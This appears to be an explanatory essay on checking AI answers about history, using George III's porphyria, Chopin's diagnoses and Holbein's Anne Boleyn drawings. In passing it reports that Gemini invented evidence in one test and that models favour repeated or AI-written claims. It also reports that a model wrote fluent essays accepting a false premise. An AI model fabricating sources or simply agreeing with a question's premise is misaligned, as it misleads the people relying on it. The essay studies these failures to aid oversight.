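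The hair is a subtler case. Science News' *King George III should have sued* reports that researchers found 17 parts per million of arsenic in it. In slides from one of their talks, published by the American Chemical Society (2012), they concluded that the arsenic plausibly explained the length and severity of "his porphyric attacks", wording that assumes he had porphyria. They traced the arsenic to contaminated antimony medicines, but doctors could have given those just as readily to a king with mania. The arsenic therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it barely helps distinguish porphyria from mania.

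The argument from ancestors can be circular. An inherited disease in the family would greatly raise the prior odds that George III had it, and Macalpine and Hunter traced porphyria back to Mary, Queen of Scots, and her son James VI and I. But if people read James's symptoms as porphyria because they already believe George had it, they cannot use James to support George's diagnosis. According to the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh's *George III and the Porphyria Myth*, some historians still use James this way, although Peters found no support for porphyria in him using a computerised diagnostic aid. Macalpine and Hunter also reported living aristocrats with the disease, who asked to remain anonymous, so readers could not check the claim.

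Even the earliest documents overlap. In November 1788 five physicians signed one letter recommending that the king move to Kew, which counts as one document, not five separate opinions. The Georgian Papers Programme notes that most of the doctors' letters to the Prince of Wales from 1810 to mid-1812 came from Sir Henry Halford. Guttmacher, Macalpine and Hunter, and Peters all drew on the royal medical papers, so when two of them agree, an overseer has two expert opinions but not twice as much evidence.

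### What a computer found in the king's letters

Rentoumi, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *The acute mania of King George III*, looked for evidence in the king's own writing instead. They compared 31 letters he wrote to politicians while he was ill, from October 1788 to April 1789, with letters from healthier periods. They left out family letters to keep the subject matter similar.

Software measured 29 features of each letter, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, and how far a compression program could shrink the text, which shows how repetitive it is. The researchers divided the letters into five groups. They trained a classifier on four groups to learn which features went with which period, then used it to assign the letters in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. The last column below gives the accuracy of a classifier that assigns every letter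 to the larger set.

| Letters compared | Accuracy | Always choosing the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Illness (31) and the six months before (21) | 75% | 60% |
| Illness (31) and the six months after (37) | 76% | 54% |
| Illness (31) and 1770–71 (47) | 70% | 60% |
| Illness (31) and 1780–81 (42) | 69% | 57% |
| Healthy: spring–summer 1770 (20) and the next autumn–winter (47) | 72% | 70% |
| Healthy: autumn–winter 1770–71 (47) and the next spring–summer (11) | 62% | 81% |

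The classifier did better than the baseline whenever one set of letters came from the illness, and no better when both came from healthy seasons. Still, it didn't separate the letters very well. In the first comparison it correctly placed 28 of the 31 illness letters, but it also placed 10 of the 21 earlier letters in the illness. A letter from the illness was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely to get that label as a letter from the months before.

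The seasonal comparisons make it less likely that the time of year explains the change. The evidence about stress is weaker. The article's text describes 1770–71 as politically stressful because of a crisis over the Falkland Islands, but one of its tables lists the same months as free of stressors. Rentoumi and colleagues never directly compared a calm healthy period with a stressful one. During the illness the king was also confined, purged and sometimes put in a straitjacket, any of which might have affected how he wrote to his ministers.

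Letter length may also explain some of the difference. The illness letters averaged 152 words, against 73 in the months after and 85 in 1770–71, and longer texts tend to repeat more words. The researchers adjusted some measures for length. But in the comparison with 1780–81, when letters averaged 127 words, the useful features all concerned sentence structure rather than vocabulary. Vocabulary did help to distinguish the illness letters from those written in the months just before. For that comparison, though, the published averages show a richer vocabulary during the illness, while the researchers describe a poorer one, possibly because someone swapped two columns.

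The most important limit is the labels. The researchers took the dates of the illness from the historical record, citing a psychiatric reassessment that Peters had co-written, so the classifier learned to separate letters that people had already sorted. The researchers also supplied the label "mania". If they had called the same 31 letters "acute porphyria", every accuracy figure would have been identical. An image-matching system has a similar problem if the identity of the sitter in its reference portrait is disputed.

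Rentoumi and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in earlier research prevent them from claiming "additional, independent evidence" for mania. They write that what they need most is texts by present-day patients with diagnosed mania. Some studies of speech in mania report a narrower vocabulary, but the researchers knew of none that reported simpler sentences. Deciding between mania and porphyria would also require letters written during attacks of porphyria. For now, the study supports the modest claim that the king's political letters changed measurably in the months when witnesses said he was ill.

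### The 400-word sentence

The university soon publicized the study in stronger terms, in a press release titled *Analysis of letters written by 'Mad' King George III supports psychiatric diagnosis* (2017). In it, Peter Garrard, one of the researchers, says the king repeated words less often when unwell, which is the opposite of what the study's text reports.

A BBC story appeared before the study was published. *The Illness of George III* (2017), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, quotes the BBC's claim that during the king's illness "a sentence containing 400 words and eight verbs was not unusual". But in the published study, his sentences averaged 44 words during the illness, compared with 55 in 1780–81, and his whole letters averaged 152. He may have written a 400-word sentence in some other letter, but the study does not report one.

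The number has spread anyway. Markel repeated it six years after the study appeared. Brighton Museums gives the number as "up to 400 words", and *King George III*, apparently a copy of an encyclopedia article, gives it as "over 400". Reviworld's *The truth about the madness of George III* presents the finding as a "fresh analysis". An AI system with web search could cite all of these as evidence that the king was manic, but an overseer should count them together as one piece of evidence.

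Shared wording is one sign of copying, and a shared mistake is a stronger one. Editors of medieval manuscripts use similar evidence to work out which scribe copied which text. *The indictment of king george iii biography*, a page of scraped text, repeats the BBC's sentence but leaves out the number of words, so it reads "a sentence containing words and eight verbs", an error nobody would make independently.

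### Theories that models have met too often

A language model learns from text in which a popular theory may appear thousands of times and its refutation only a few. This imbalance can favour claims like the porphyria diagnosis, which film summaries and old textbooks still repeat. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) cite earlier experiments in which models favoured information that appeared more often, and they measured how strong the effect of repetition can be.

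Researchers gave 13 models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and things, so the models could not answer from memory. When a government agency made one claim and a social media user made the other, most models preferred the agency. When the researchers showed the user's claim twice, all 13 models favoured the user, although the second copy contained nothing new. Two different users making the same claim in separate entries had a similar effect, but when the researchers merged the two users into one entry, the models went back to preferring the agency.

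Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not remove it. Further training of one small model cut it by up to 79%. These were fairly small models that had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so stronger ones may do better. The experiment tested repetition in a prompt, which is close to what happens when a model searches the web but different from repetition in training. A practical step for the overseer is therefore to merge the copies before giving the model the evidence.

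An overseer should suspect circular evidence when an answer appeals to what "historians widely believe" and cites only modern works. The overseer can ask who first proposed the theory, in what year, and from which documents. They can also ask for the best published objection, then check whether the model's evidence existed before the theory did.

Sometimes a widely repeated claim has no original record behind it. *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery* (Danziger, 2025) describes how the writer Elon Danziger tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the origin of the Baptistery of San Giovanni in Florence. For centuries, many people had believed that Pope Nicholas II consecrated the building in 1059, but no known document records the ceremony. People inferred it from his dealings with other Florentine churches that year, so even a thousand books giving the date would contain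 no firsthand evidence of it.

According to DT Next's *Cracking the mystery*, a reprint of the essay, ChatGPT and Claude found the gap after some prompting but did not treat it as suspicious, and Gemini invented evidence that filled it. None of them recommended a 2006 book by the art historian Guido Tigler, who argued for a later date than most scholars accept. Like most scholars, Danziger rejected that date, but the book had made him doubt the accepted timeline. He thinks the chatbots left it out because its view is unpopular, which is plausible, though they may instead have had little of its text.

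Danziger judged the chatbots partly by whether they reached his conclusion that Pope Gregory VII led the project, but a chatbot that disagreed was not necessarily wrong. Agreement would not have meant much either, because a chatbot could have repeated the theory he published in 2024. *I asked ChatGPT…*, a May 2025 test on word origins, avoided that problem by comparing ChatGPT's answers with drafts the tester had not yet published. Danziger's one informal trial of 2025 chatbots can't support his larger view that AI is incapable of discovery. But it suggests that an overseer could usefully ask a chatbot for the document that records the event itself, and for the scholars who reject the usual account, with their reasons. The overseer then has to look up the document, because the chatbot may have made it up.

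### Pages written by AI, and models that agree

A model that searches the web may also retrieve text that another model wrote. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models given conflicting passages tended to prefer the AI-generated one. Evidence can quickly become circular this way. If a museum publishes an AI system's guess about a portrait, a later system may find the page and cite the museum as an authority for the same guess.

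It's often impossible to tell whether AI wrote a page. Perhaps nobody outside Reviworld knows who or what wrote its article on the king, but an overseer can discount it anyway because it adds no document, closely follows the points of the BBC story, and presents old work as new. Pages without a named author, a date or a reference deserve the same treatment. The overseer can ask the model for the publication date of every page it used and the source each page gives, and then ask it to answer again using only material from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the support disappears, it came from the newer pages, and each of them needs tracing. Material from before that date can still be copied, as the porphyria story was.

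Several models giving the same answer may be no better evidence than several web pages, because their makers train them on much of the same text and their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, about double the researchers' baselines or more. The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

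Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. None of these figures proves that shared training data is the cause, since a plausible wrong option can mislead models with different training. The figures also come from questions with known answers, and nobody can measure the overlap on George III. But they are a good reason not to multiply five models' likelihood ratios as if the models were independent.

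When models agree on a claim about the past, an overseer can ask each one, in a separate conversation, for the earliest document behind its answer and the exact passage it relies on. If five models all say George III had porphyria and their references all lead back to Macalpine and Hunter's 1966 paper, the overseer has only one argument to assess. If one model cites a doctor's note that the other four missed, and the overseer confirms that the note exists, that answer may be stronger evidence than the other four together.

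## Testing for present-day assumptions

An overseer who has traced a claim to a genuine document still has to check how later writers have interpreted that document. In February 1826 Frédéric Chopin, then fifteen, wrote to a friend that he was ill, like everybody else, and that his glands were swollen. *The Disease of Chopin*, a review of his medical history, reports that he had recovered by September. Modern doctors call the swelling "cervical lymphadenitis", meaning inflamed lymph nodes in the neck. Chorba (2023), in *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis*, lists it among the complaints of his adult life. Witt and Dobosz (2021), in *Inheritance vs. infectivity as a mechanism of malady and death*, suggest, with a question mark, that bacteria of the tuberculosis family caused it. They may be right, but Chopin reported only swollen glands, at a time when everyone around him was ill too.

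### Later knowledge, later categories, later values

Critics use the word "presentism" for three different habits, and these are not equally harmful.

Using later knowledge means explaining an old event with facts that nobody had at the time. Robert Koch announced the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, 33 years after Chopin's death. A historian may still say that it infected Chopin, because bacteria infected people long before anyone knew about them. Later knowledge misleads when a writer assumes that people in the past had it. Chopin's doctors had neither bacteriology nor X-rays, so it would be wrong to blame carelessness for their failure to confirm tuberculosis.

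Imposing later categories means sorting past experience into kinds that people of the time did not recognise. In a sermon of 1691, John Moore, Bishop of Norwich, described "religious melancholy", whose sufferers feared that God would reject their worship and had blasphemous thoughts that grew stronger the more they fought them. In *Diagnosing OCD in the past*, Edge agrees that this sounds like obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted recurring thoughts and perform repetitive acts to relieve them. But she refuses to equate the two, because the quotation includes only the parts of a longer work that fit OCD, and because Moore was describing a religious problem with a religious solution.

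Different remedies are weak evidence on their own that religious melancholy and OCD are different conditions, since people have also prayed over broken legs. However, a broken leg leaves a mark on the bone, and nobody has a physical test that could show religious melancholy and OCD to be the same condition. How a reader interprets the sufferers' prayers therefore depends entirely on the category, and a reader who classifies the sufferers as having OCD will see the prayers as symptoms.

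Judging by later values means treating what people once admired as a defect, or the reverse. Several nineteenth-century psychologists diagnosed the preacher and writer John Bunyan with mental disorders, partly because he worried intensely about his salvation. Edge quotes the literary scholar Paul Cefalu, who points out that Bunyan's culture accepted and even recommended such worry as a step towards receiving God's grace.

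A statement that relies on present-day knowledge can be sound as an explanation of a past event but unfair as a judgement of the people involved. *The Disease of Chopin* calls his treatment, which included bloodletting, fully inadequate by today's standards. The treatment may well have made him worse, and later knowledge helps to explain why. But the remark would be unfair as a criticism of his doctors, because no effective drug for tuberculosis existed until 1944.

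### Can anyone avoid the present?

Historians object most strongly to applying later categories to the past. Arrizabalaga opens his article by criticising the assumption that today's ideas of disease are the "truest" because medicine has gradually progressed towards them. Someone who assumes this has decided in advance which parts of an old record matter. People who diagnose past illnesses this way choose only among modern options, and in *Retrospective diagnosis* Poskett complains that even the more careful attempts can feel like a multiple-choice question with historical decoration.

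Muramoto replies that nobody can view the past from outside time. Even if Chopin's illness was a fixed fact whatever anyone called it, a historian would still need modern methods and language to identify it. Muramoto also argues that critics are inconsistent when they want both a diagnosis in period terms and laboratory proof of it, because doctors before the nineteenth century diagnosed by describing symptoms and did not try to verify one disease against another.

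The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued more generally that historical understanding is a "fusion of horizons" rather than the recovery of an uncontaminated past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this fusion as a meeting of different worlds that reflect on their differences.

These replies show that it is unreasonable to demand a view of the past with nothing modern in it, but they don't make every modern label acceptable. Two doctors can both depend on the medicine of their own day, but if only one has examined any remains, that doctor's diagnosis has more support. Gadamer also asks the reader to notice the differences between the past and the present, and someone who reads "religious melancholy" as an old name for OCD overlooks them.

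### Chopin's diagnoses since 1899

Chopin was ill for most of his life. He had a persistent cough and shortness of breath, later coughed up blood, and died in Paris in 1849 at 39. His contemporaries called such an illness consumption. His doctors were reluctant to diagnose tuberculosis, which Chorba attributes to the stigma of the disease.

The anatomist Jean Cruveilhier carried out an autopsy, but a fire in the Paris police archives destroyed his report in 1871, which left later doctors free to propose almost any diagnosis. Hektoen International, an online journal of medical history, says that he confirmed tuberculosis of the lungs and larynx. Witt and Dobosz are more cautious. They say that only a former pupil's vague account survives, and that, surprisingly, it describes the disease as having damaged the heart more than the lungs.

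Karenberg's article *Retrospective diagnosis* uses Chopin as its test case and traces ten diagnoses made since 1899. Five concern his breathing and range from tuberculosis to two inherited disorders, cystic fibrosis and alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency. The other five are psychiatric and range from "psychasthenia", an obsolete term for a mixture of anxiety, obsession and exhaustion, to bipolar disorder. Karenberg found that the sequence of diagnoses closely followed clinical research on the same diseases. Muramoto describes historians' complaint that it makes no sense to relabel a past event without new historical evidence.

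Karenberg later told the writer Sam Kean that someone usually diagnoses a historical celebrity with a newly discovered disease within about a decade. The Dish's *Retro-Diagnosis* reproduces the remark. Some diagnoses proposed for Chopin took longer. Doctors first described cystic fibrosis as a separate disease in 1938, but the proposal that Chopin had it dates from 1987. They first described alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency in 1963, and the proposal that he had it dates from 1994.

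The match with medical research does not by itself discredit the proposals. Nobody could have suggested cystic fibrosis before someone had described it, so the proposals would appear in the same order whether they came from real progress or from fashion. The evidence behind each new proposal distinguishes the two.

The case that Chopin had cystic fibrosis relies on facts that biographers already knew. His younger sister Emilia died at 14 of a similar lung disease. Fatty food gave him severe diarrhoea, and he had no children despite a long relationship with the novelist George Sand. Cystic fibrosis runs in families, impairs digestion and usually makes men infertile, so a single disease would account for all of this. Applying a newer diagnosis is legitimate here, since a disease that doctors discovered later may explain old records better than the diseases known at the time.

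Cystic fibrosis explains Chopin's bowel trouble, his childlessness and the illness among his siblings little better than tuberculosis does. Siblings can infect one another with tuberculosis, the disease can attack the bowel, and childlessness has many causes. Casts of Chopin's left hand, which the sculptor Auguste Clésinger made after Chopin's death, also show none of the fingertip swelling that advanced cystic fibrosis typically causes. Tuberculosis was also far more likely to begin with, because it caused between a quarter and a third of all deaths in Chopin's time, whereas cystic fibrosis is rare.

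Alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency is even harder to support. People with it have too little of a protein that protects the lungs, and may develop emphysema, in which the lungs' air sacs break down. Doctors diagnose the disorder by measuring the protein in blood serum, and nobody has any of Chopin's. Even Muramoto says this diagnosis makes no sense. One could say that Chopin's symptoms were consistent with the disorder, but that would add little, because doctors find it very difficult to tell from ordinary emphysema by symptoms alone.

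The psychiatric diagnoses have no physical evidence to draw on. Karenberg (2015), in *Frédéric Chopin and his neuropsychiatric problems*, calls the attempts to fit Chopin's depressive moods into a modern category "erudite speculation" and turns to the culture and medicine of Chopin's time. Scientific American's *Did romantic composer Chopin suffer from epilepsy-induced hallucinations?* reported in 2011 on a diagnosis of temporal lobe epilepsy based on old testimony from Sand and a pupil about things he had seen. Such testimony can fit several explanations. In February 1837, for example, Chopin heard knocking at his door and saw death standing there, but he had influenza and a high fever at the time.

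### New evidence or a new label?

An overseer can ask whether any revised claim about the past changed because of new evidence about the case or because of a new label.

New evidence about Chopin appeared in April 2014, when a small group that included Witt and Dobosz examined his heart. His sister Ludwika had taken it to Warsaw in a jar of preserving liquid, probably brandy. The group opened its crypt in the Church of the Holy Cross at night and had about an hour. They had no scanner and left the jar sealed, so they relied on what they could see and photograph. The heart was enlarged, mainly on the right side, which is typical of long-standing lung disease. It had a white, frost-like coating and three pale nodules up to a centimetre across on its surface. Witt and Dobosz concluded that Chopin very probably had tuberculosis for many years, and that it had finally inflamed the membrane around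 his heart.

Witt co-wrote a 2003 article that called cystic fibrosis a probable cause of Chopin's death. He changed his mind after seeing the heart, whereas the earlier changes of diagnosis had followed changes in medicine.

| Diagnosis of Chopin | What was new about the disease | What was new about Chopin |
|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis, 1987 | Doctors had described it since his death | Nothing |
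| Alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, 1994 | Doctors had described it since his death | Nothing |
| Temporal lobe epilepsy, 2011 | A modern reading of his visions | Nothing |
| Tuberculosis with inflammation around the heart, 2017 onwards | Nothing | The appearance of his heart |

The inspection did not rule out every other diagnosis. Sarcoidosis can cause similar nodules, though Witt and Dobosz set it aside because it did not fit Chopin's medical history. A person can also have both tuberculosis and an inherited disorder. The Polish Academy of Sciences' *Polish scientists closer to explaining the cause of Chopin’s death* says the rival diagnoses "may seem outdated", but Witt and Dobosz accept that only genetic analysis could exclude them. They oppose ever opening the jar and recommend the next inspection for around 2065.

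They suggest testing the remains of Chopin's parents and of Emilia instead. This could do more to exclude cystic fibrosis than to confirm it. A child normally develops the disease only by inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. If either parent had no faulty copy, Chopin almost certainly did not have the disease. If both carried one, he would still have had only a one in four chance of inheriting it.

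The question also applies to AI answers. When a newer model gives a different diagnosis from an older one, or names a different sitter for a portrait, the overseer can ask what anyone learned about that person or picture in between. If the model can name only an advance in medicine or a new theory, the overseer should treat its answer as another reading of the same records. If it is a better reading, it should explain some recorded detail that the old one explained badly.

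### How well models write from inside a period

A model might avoid modern labels if it could reason as people of the time did. Underwood and colleagues built a benchmark called Chronologic to measure how close models come to doing this. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised. When they removed obscure names from passages in 16 of the books, four models supplied none of them in 240 attempts.

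Each question comes with a context, because people of the same period disagreed. In one, the model has to say how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject, whereas a British government commission had credited Macaulay in 1882. A model that gave the commission's view would sound authentically Victorian but would misrepresent Basu's view.

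Scoring such answers is difficult because many sentences could be plausible. For 346 of the hardest questions, the researchers collected real passages and several weaker answers, then had an AI judge compare them in pairs and pick the one that better suited the context. They used the results to calculate a strength for every answer, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. If one answer has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, the judge should prefer the stronger one in three out of four comparisons. The researchers then compared each model's answer with the whole set and set the scale so that an average real passage would score 90.

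The best models answered more than 90% of the knowledge questions correctly. When asked to write a passage that could have come from a given context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, about 18 points below a real passage. GPT-6 Astra was effectively tied at 71.4. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 26, so later models may well close the gap with real passages. Judging these passages isn't easy for people either. Two human readers comparing the same pair of answers agreed two-thirds of the time, and they agreed with the automatic ranking about as often.

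The remaining faults are often exaggerations. Models gave characters in nineteenth-century novels "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them, and made women too pious. Quaint language therefore doesn't show that an answer is historically sound. Other faults are harder to see. An 1888 medical textbook said that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model wrote of the "primary driver" of blood flow. The model's phrase was rare before 1960 and changes the meaning, because "primary" implies that there are other drivers.

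In another experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 the same questions but gave it the wrong contexts. Its scores fell by 6 points on filling in missing text, 7 on knowledge and 14 on writing. Models evidently use the context they receive, which helps when the context is right. But an overseer can expect a worse answer if they ask about "a medieval king" when the records concern a ninth-century one, or if they put the wrong date in the prompt.

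Reasoning models were better at recognising period writing than at producing it. When shown one of their own answers that had scored below half marks beside a real passage, the models picked out the real passage 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model is therefore worth asking to look for anachronisms in its own answer. The overseer should supply a genuine text of the same date and kind for comparison, since the models in the experiment had one. This check can catch modern wording and assumptions, but it can't catch a wrong conclusion in an unverifiable claim, because there is no correct answer to compare with the model's.

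Chronologic covers one language and one century, and published writing overrepresents the educated. A high score would be weak evidence of how well a model represents a labourer of 1850, and even weaker evidence of how well it represents Alfred's court.

### Models trained only on old text

Another approach is to train a model without any modern text. Talkie-1930, a fairly small model, was trained only on text written before 1930. That text doesn't mention alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, which was identified later, so the model cannot suggest it as a diagnosis for Chopin.

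Underwood and colleagues tested models for presentism in two ways. They first measured which of several answers each model gave the highest probability, without asking it to write anything. On questions with missing text, Talkie-1930 ranked the real answer first 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger model trained mostly on modern text. Models like Qwen can do worse than guessing because they assign higher probability to wrong answers in modern language than to right answers in old language.

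When the models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. The instruction-following version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9 on writing from within a context, less than half the best score, and 22.6 on knowledge. It also wasn't especially good at matching the style of a particular decade. On average, its answers read as if written about 13 years after the target date, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra. Training only on old text does not teach a model to tell the 1840s from the 1920s, and more of the surviving books come from the later decades.

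For an overseer, such a model is most promising as a check on language. It could estimate whether a phrase in an AI system's account of the 1880s was likely at the time, although Underwood and colleagues found no model accurate enough yet to be a firm basis for this sort of research. It is much less useful for establishing what happened. The training data of a model that stops at 1930 contains plenty of hindsight about Chopin, because it covers 81 years of writing from after his death, including work on Koch's bacterium and on psychasthenia. Even a model that stopped at 1849 could show only what writers of the day, who could not see into his lungs, were likely to say about his illness.

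### Right facts, wrong time

A model that knows many facts about a period may still place them incorrectly. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving examinations in history from 2023 to 2025. The best model scored 96.6%, while the human average was 44.1%. The researchers then examined the answers that received no marks and found two recurring failures.

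One error, called source decontextualization, is to reason from what a document describes without considering that somebody wrote it at a particular time. Asked which of three documents was the oldest, most of the models recognised the documents but could not put them in order. On a similar question, six of the eight models worked out the sequence from the contents instead of from who had written each text and when, and failed every time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the exceptions, which suggests that newer models may be overcoming the problem.

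The same mistake affects claims about illness. Important evidence for Martin Luther's supposed OCD comes from a description of his religious terrors by his protégé Philipp Melanchthon. Edge notes that such accounts could emphasise a man's piety, because his contemporaries saw this suffering as good. If a model treats Melanchthon's description as a list of symptoms, it leaves out who wrote it and why.

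The other failure is temporal disorientation, in which a model names the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order. It was most common in questions about communist Poland. An overseer can look for it by asking the model to date every person, document and medical idea in its answer, then checking whether each existed in the period where the answer places it.

Some essay topics called for an argument against the statement in the question, but GPT-5.4 failed to provide one in two-thirds of those attempts. Under the official marking scheme, essays that took the wrong side scored almost the same as those that took the right one. An overseer who asks "How did cystic fibrosis shape Chopin's life?" therefore invites the model to agree that he had the disease, and may get a fluent essay with no sign of the problem. It is safer to ask "What is recorded about Chopin's illness?"

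### Taking the label away

To find out how much of a claim comes from the present, an overseer can begin by restating it in terms that people of the time would have understood. "Chopin had tuberculosis" becomes "Chopin had consumption", a less exact claim, but one his contemporaries could have accepted or disputed. "Chopin had alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency" becomes something like "Chopin had a long disease of the chest", which loses almost all the specific detail. The diagnosis could still be correct. Evidence from Beethoven's hair, for example, supports the claim that he had hepatitis B, which nobody in 1827 could have understood. But whatever the restatement loses needs physical evidence, because no written record from the period can establish it directly.

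If an AI system does the restating, the overseer should give it the exact date and place and say whose point of view to take. For mental suffering, Edge suggests changing the question as well. Scholars have diagnosed Charles Darwin with conditions including OCD, Asperger's syndrome and panic disorder. She would instead ask how Darwin and the people around him understood his suffering and dealt with it, a question historians can answer from letters and diaries.

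The overseer then asks what contemporaries recorded, in their own words, with the author and date of each record. Translations and summaries need care because they can turn "swollen glands" into "cervical lymphadenitis" without any new evidence. In November 1826 Chopin wrote that his doctors had prescribed long walks, and he also mentioned drinks to make him vomit and a diet of oatmeal. This is good evidence of how they treated him, but it does not identify his disease.

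Last, the overseer deletes the modern label and reads what remains. James Boswell, the biographer of the eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson, recorded that Johnson skipped over cracks in the pavement and touched doorknobs. Some modern writers say he had OCD. A doctor can diagnose OCD only in someone who has both compulsive acts and the obsessive thoughts behind them. The label therefore adds a claim about Johnson's thoughts, and Edge finds very little evidence of what he was thinking. Without the label, the claim is that Johnson had odd, repeated habits of movement, which Boswell's notes support well.

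## Working out how much a match score proves

Many AI answers about the past are numbers. An image-matching system may give two painted faces a similarity score of 77 out of 100, or an authentication company may say a picture is 85.7% likely to be genuine. Neither number is the probability that a historical claim is true. To weigh either one as evidence, an overseer needs to know its likelihood ratio.

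Working out how much a match score proves requires two distributions showing how often each score occurs, one for cases where the claim is true and one for cases where a stated rival claim is true. For example, the first might come from comparing portraits of mothers with portraits of their daughters, and the second from comparing portraits of unrelated women. The likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that score close to the observed score, divided by the share of rival cases that do.

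### Two drawings by Holbein

Anne Boleyn, the second wife of Henry VIII and mother of Elizabeth I, was queen of England from 1533 until her execution in 1536. A curator at London's National Portrait Gallery says in Smithsonian magazine's *Did Facial Recognition Find a Lost Portrait of Anne Boleyn?* that no painted portrait from her lifetime can be identified with absolute certainty. But Hans Holbein the Younger drew many people at Henry's court, and two of his drawings in the Royal Collection may show her. One is of a light-haired woman in profile, with a double chin and an eighteenth-century inscription naming her as "Anna Bollein Queen". The other is of an unidentified woman, slim and dark-haired, who faces the viewer.

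In March 2026, Davies, Ugail and Stork argued in *Reassessing Anne Boleyn and other Boleyn women in Holbein drawings using facial recognition* that the unnamed drawing is the better candidate. Karen Davies, an independent historian, did the historical research. Hassan Ugail, a mathematician at the University of Bradford, ran the facial recognition, and David Stork of Stanford University reviewed the method.

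The researchers used AdaFace, a face-recognition model designed to cope with images of uneven quality. It turned each face into a list of 512 numbers, and they compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. AI CERTs' *Hans Holbein AI Study Reidentifies Anne Boleyn Portrait* reports that they then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100, though its publisher warns that AI may have written parts of the article. If they used the simplest rescaling, which turns −1 into 0 and 1 into 100, two lists at right angles would score 50. However they rescaled the results, a score of 77 does not mean that two people share 77% of their features.

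The team compared 81 of Holbein's preparatory drawings. They expected these to record proportions accurately, because Holbein drew them from life and his workshop pricked or traced some of them to transfer the outlines to finished paintings. None of them was securely identified as Anne, so the team looked for a family resemblance to her daughter, Elizabeth. For reference they used an oil painting of Elizabeth at about 13, attributed to a different artist, William Scrots. The unnamed drawing scored 76.9 against it and the labelled drawing scored 75.4.

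### The case from documents

"We started with the history and tested the face," Davies says in the University of Bradford's account of the study, reproduced in WNY Chamber's *AI questions validity of famous Anne Boleyn sketch*. People who knew Anne described her as dark-haired and slender, and she reportedly joked about her "little neck" before her execution. The unnamed woman fits this description. Holbein noted that her dress was velvet and damask, and he drew her on the pink paper he used in England between 1532 and 1543. The researchers also say someone cut out and remounted the drawing with unusual care, which they take as a sign that an early owner thought it important.

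Most of these facts fit Anne but barely distinguish her from other women at court. Any courtier who sat for Holbein in those years could appear on pink paper in expensive clothes, so the likelihood ratio for the paper and the dress is close to 1. Dark hair is slightly more useful, since the ratio would be 2 if half the women at court had it. The mounting adds little, because nobody knows who ordered it or why.

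The researchers' case against the labelled drawing is stronger. Its sitter has light hair and a heavy build, which conflict with the descriptions of Anne. The inscription is supposedly a copy of one from the mid-sixteenth century, but nobody has verified the original. Only about 15% of the 81 drawings have a secure identification from the time, and some of the later labels are certainly wrong. One drawing of Anne's cousin Henry Howard, for example, carried his father's name. In 1649, Wenceslaus Hollar published an engraving of Anne based on yet another Holbein. Davies and colleagues suggest that the labelled drawing shows Anne's mother, Elizabeth Howard, and that someone later confused the two women.

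Defenders of the label trace it to Sir John Cheke, a secretary to Henry's son Edward VI. Cheke got some other sitters wrong, but he had known Anne. The Anne Boleyn Files' *PortraitTuesday the Holbein drawing of Anne Boleyn* quotes the art historian Bendor Grosvenor, who wrote that it "seems inconceivable that he would get Anne's identification wrong". Royal Collection Trust's *Anne Boleyn (c.1500-1536)* adds that the woman's nightgown may be one that Henry gave Anne, and that her hair may once have looked darker because wear has removed some of its pigment.

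Davies and colleagues reply that excusing some wrong labels while treating others as authoritative distorts the evidence. That is a fair warning, but labels can differ in reliability, and a courtier was less likely to misidentify a queen than a minor gentlewoman. The copyist is a greater source of doubt. Cheke's knowledge of Anne helps only if the eighteenth-century inscription faithfully repeats what he wrote.

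In the video *Has facial recognition identified Anne Boleyn in a Hans Holbein drawing?*, a historian questions the identification of the mother. Elizabeth Howard had married by 1501, so she was born no later than 1489 and was at least 43 when Holbein returned to England. The researchers connect the double chin with an illness recorded in April 1536, when she would have been at least 47. The historian thinks the woman in the drawing looks much younger. She also doubts the Trust's explanation of the hair, because the dark chalk would have had to rub off evenly and leave the hairline sharp.

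### How known pairs scored

Grosvenor called the research "a load of rubbish", according to Eastern Eye's *Anne Boleyn's true likeness discovered through facial recognition analysis*, and he told the BBC much the same. Smithsonian magazine reports his more useful criticism, that the conclusions rest on "statistical noise". He also doubts that anyone can judge family resemblance between portraits by different artists in different media. The historian's video goes through the study's other scores, which give some idea of how large the noise is.

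| Pair of pictures | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Mary Howard and her brother Henry, both by Holbein | 85.5 |
| Elizabeth and a portrait of Anne painted decades after her death | 84.4 |
| Two Holbein drawings of Henry Howard | 84.1 |
| The unnamed woman and Mary Howard | 80.6 |
| The unnamed drawing and the labelled drawing | 78.3 |
| The unnamed drawing and Elizabeth | 76.9 |
| The labelled drawing and Elizabeth | 75.4 |

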